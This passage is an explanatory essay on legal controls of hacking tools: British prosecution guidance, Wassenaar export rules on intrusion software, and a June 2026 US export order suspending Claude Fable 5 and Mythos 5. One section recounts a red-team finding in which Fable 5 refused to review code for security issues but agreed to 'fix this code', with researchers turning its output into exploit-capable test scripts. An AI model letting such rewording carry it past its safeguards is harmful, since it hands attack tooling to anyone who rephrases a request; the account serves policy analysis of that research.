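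Guidance for British prosecutors reduces this risk by telling them to consider whether a tool has widespread legitimate uses and whether its supplier sells it through legitimate channels. These criteria most help established products. A new exploit on a personal website may be just as useful for testing, but it has no customers whose use would show that it is legitimate.

### Export controls on intrusion software

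Export law distinguishes scanning from exploitation more directly. The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about 40 countries on which weapons and dual-use goods to control, and each applies the list through its own laws. In December 2013, its members added an entry on "intrusion software", partly to restrict sales of spyware to repressive governments.

The definition of intrusion software covers software that is specially designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, and that then extracts or changes data or makes a program run instructions supplied from outside. A scanner that reads code or compares version numbers does none of this. The controls applied to the systems used to create, deliver or command intrusion software and to the technical knowledge needed to develop it, but not to the intrusion software itself.

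Researchers objected mainly to the control on knowledge. A German researcher explaining a browser exploit to the browser's American developers might have needed an export licence, leaving the flaw unfixed while the application was pending. Katie Moussouris, who helped renegotiate the entry for the United States, writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the broad wording threatened "catastrophic delays for defenders". In 2015, the US Commerce Department proposed rules to apply the entry, then abandoned them after hundreds of objections.

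In 2017, Wassenaar's members exempted technical knowledge shared for vulnerability disclosure or incident response with people responsible for fixing a flaw or dealing with an attack. The German researcher can therefore send the exploit's details to the browser's developers without a licence, but may need one to sell the same details to a foreign surveillance company. Wassenaar's controls also generally exclude software that anyone can obtain without restrictions, so a control on a commercial exploit framework may not apply to a free one.

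### The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export law to order Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and those it employed, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) notes that the government's letter cited national security but gave no specific details of the concern. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter relied on a rule about military intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, yet it barred people of every foreign nationality. It didn't explain which military intelligence uses the models enabled.

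The order followed the Amazon researchers' report on bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, and people described that evidence very differently. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, quotes David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, as saying the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". In its first statement, Anthropic mentioned only the discovery of a few minor, previously known flaws. It later acknowledged the exploit demonstration, on 30 June.

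Moussouris, who read the report at Anthropic's request and opposed the order, gives a more detailed account. The researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with planted ones. Fable 5 refused to "review the code for security issues" but agreed to "fix this code". The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

Part of the disagreement may arise because a script that properly tests a repair has to try the attack the repair is supposed to stop. A developer may call that script a patch test, but someone who runs it against an unpatched copy may be using an exploit. How dangerous the script is depends on whether it only triggers the flaw or also gains something useful, and the public accounts don't establish which it does.

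The suspension also took the models away from defenders. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that more than 100 technology and security executives asked the government to reverse the suspension. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official responsible for export controls, later told Congress that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

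### Finding flaws, exploiting them and the order

The order did not distinguish between finding flaws and exploiting them. It applied to the two models as a whole, so a foreign programmer could no longer use Fable 5 even to check their own code. It also treated the models the same way, although their safeguards differed.

The government might have been able to issue a narrower order. US export rules define controlled technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and Rozenshtein suggests that this could include some of a model's answers. If so, the government could have restricted instructions for building attack software without restricting ordinary bug reports. Anthropic would still have had to separate the two, and its classifiers could do that only imperfectly.

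Lawyers also questioned whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. The *Harvard Law Review* essay argues that users receive only the model's answers, not its weights or code, and that regulators had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Rozenshtein considers the legal framework plausible but notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law may not cover it. A company sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the order a week later.

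The order ended in stages. On 26 June, the Commerce Department allowed Mythos 5 to return for "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic meanwhile trained the new classifier for Fable 5. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Mythos 5, which had looser limits on exploitation, returned first because the government had approved the organisations that would use it.
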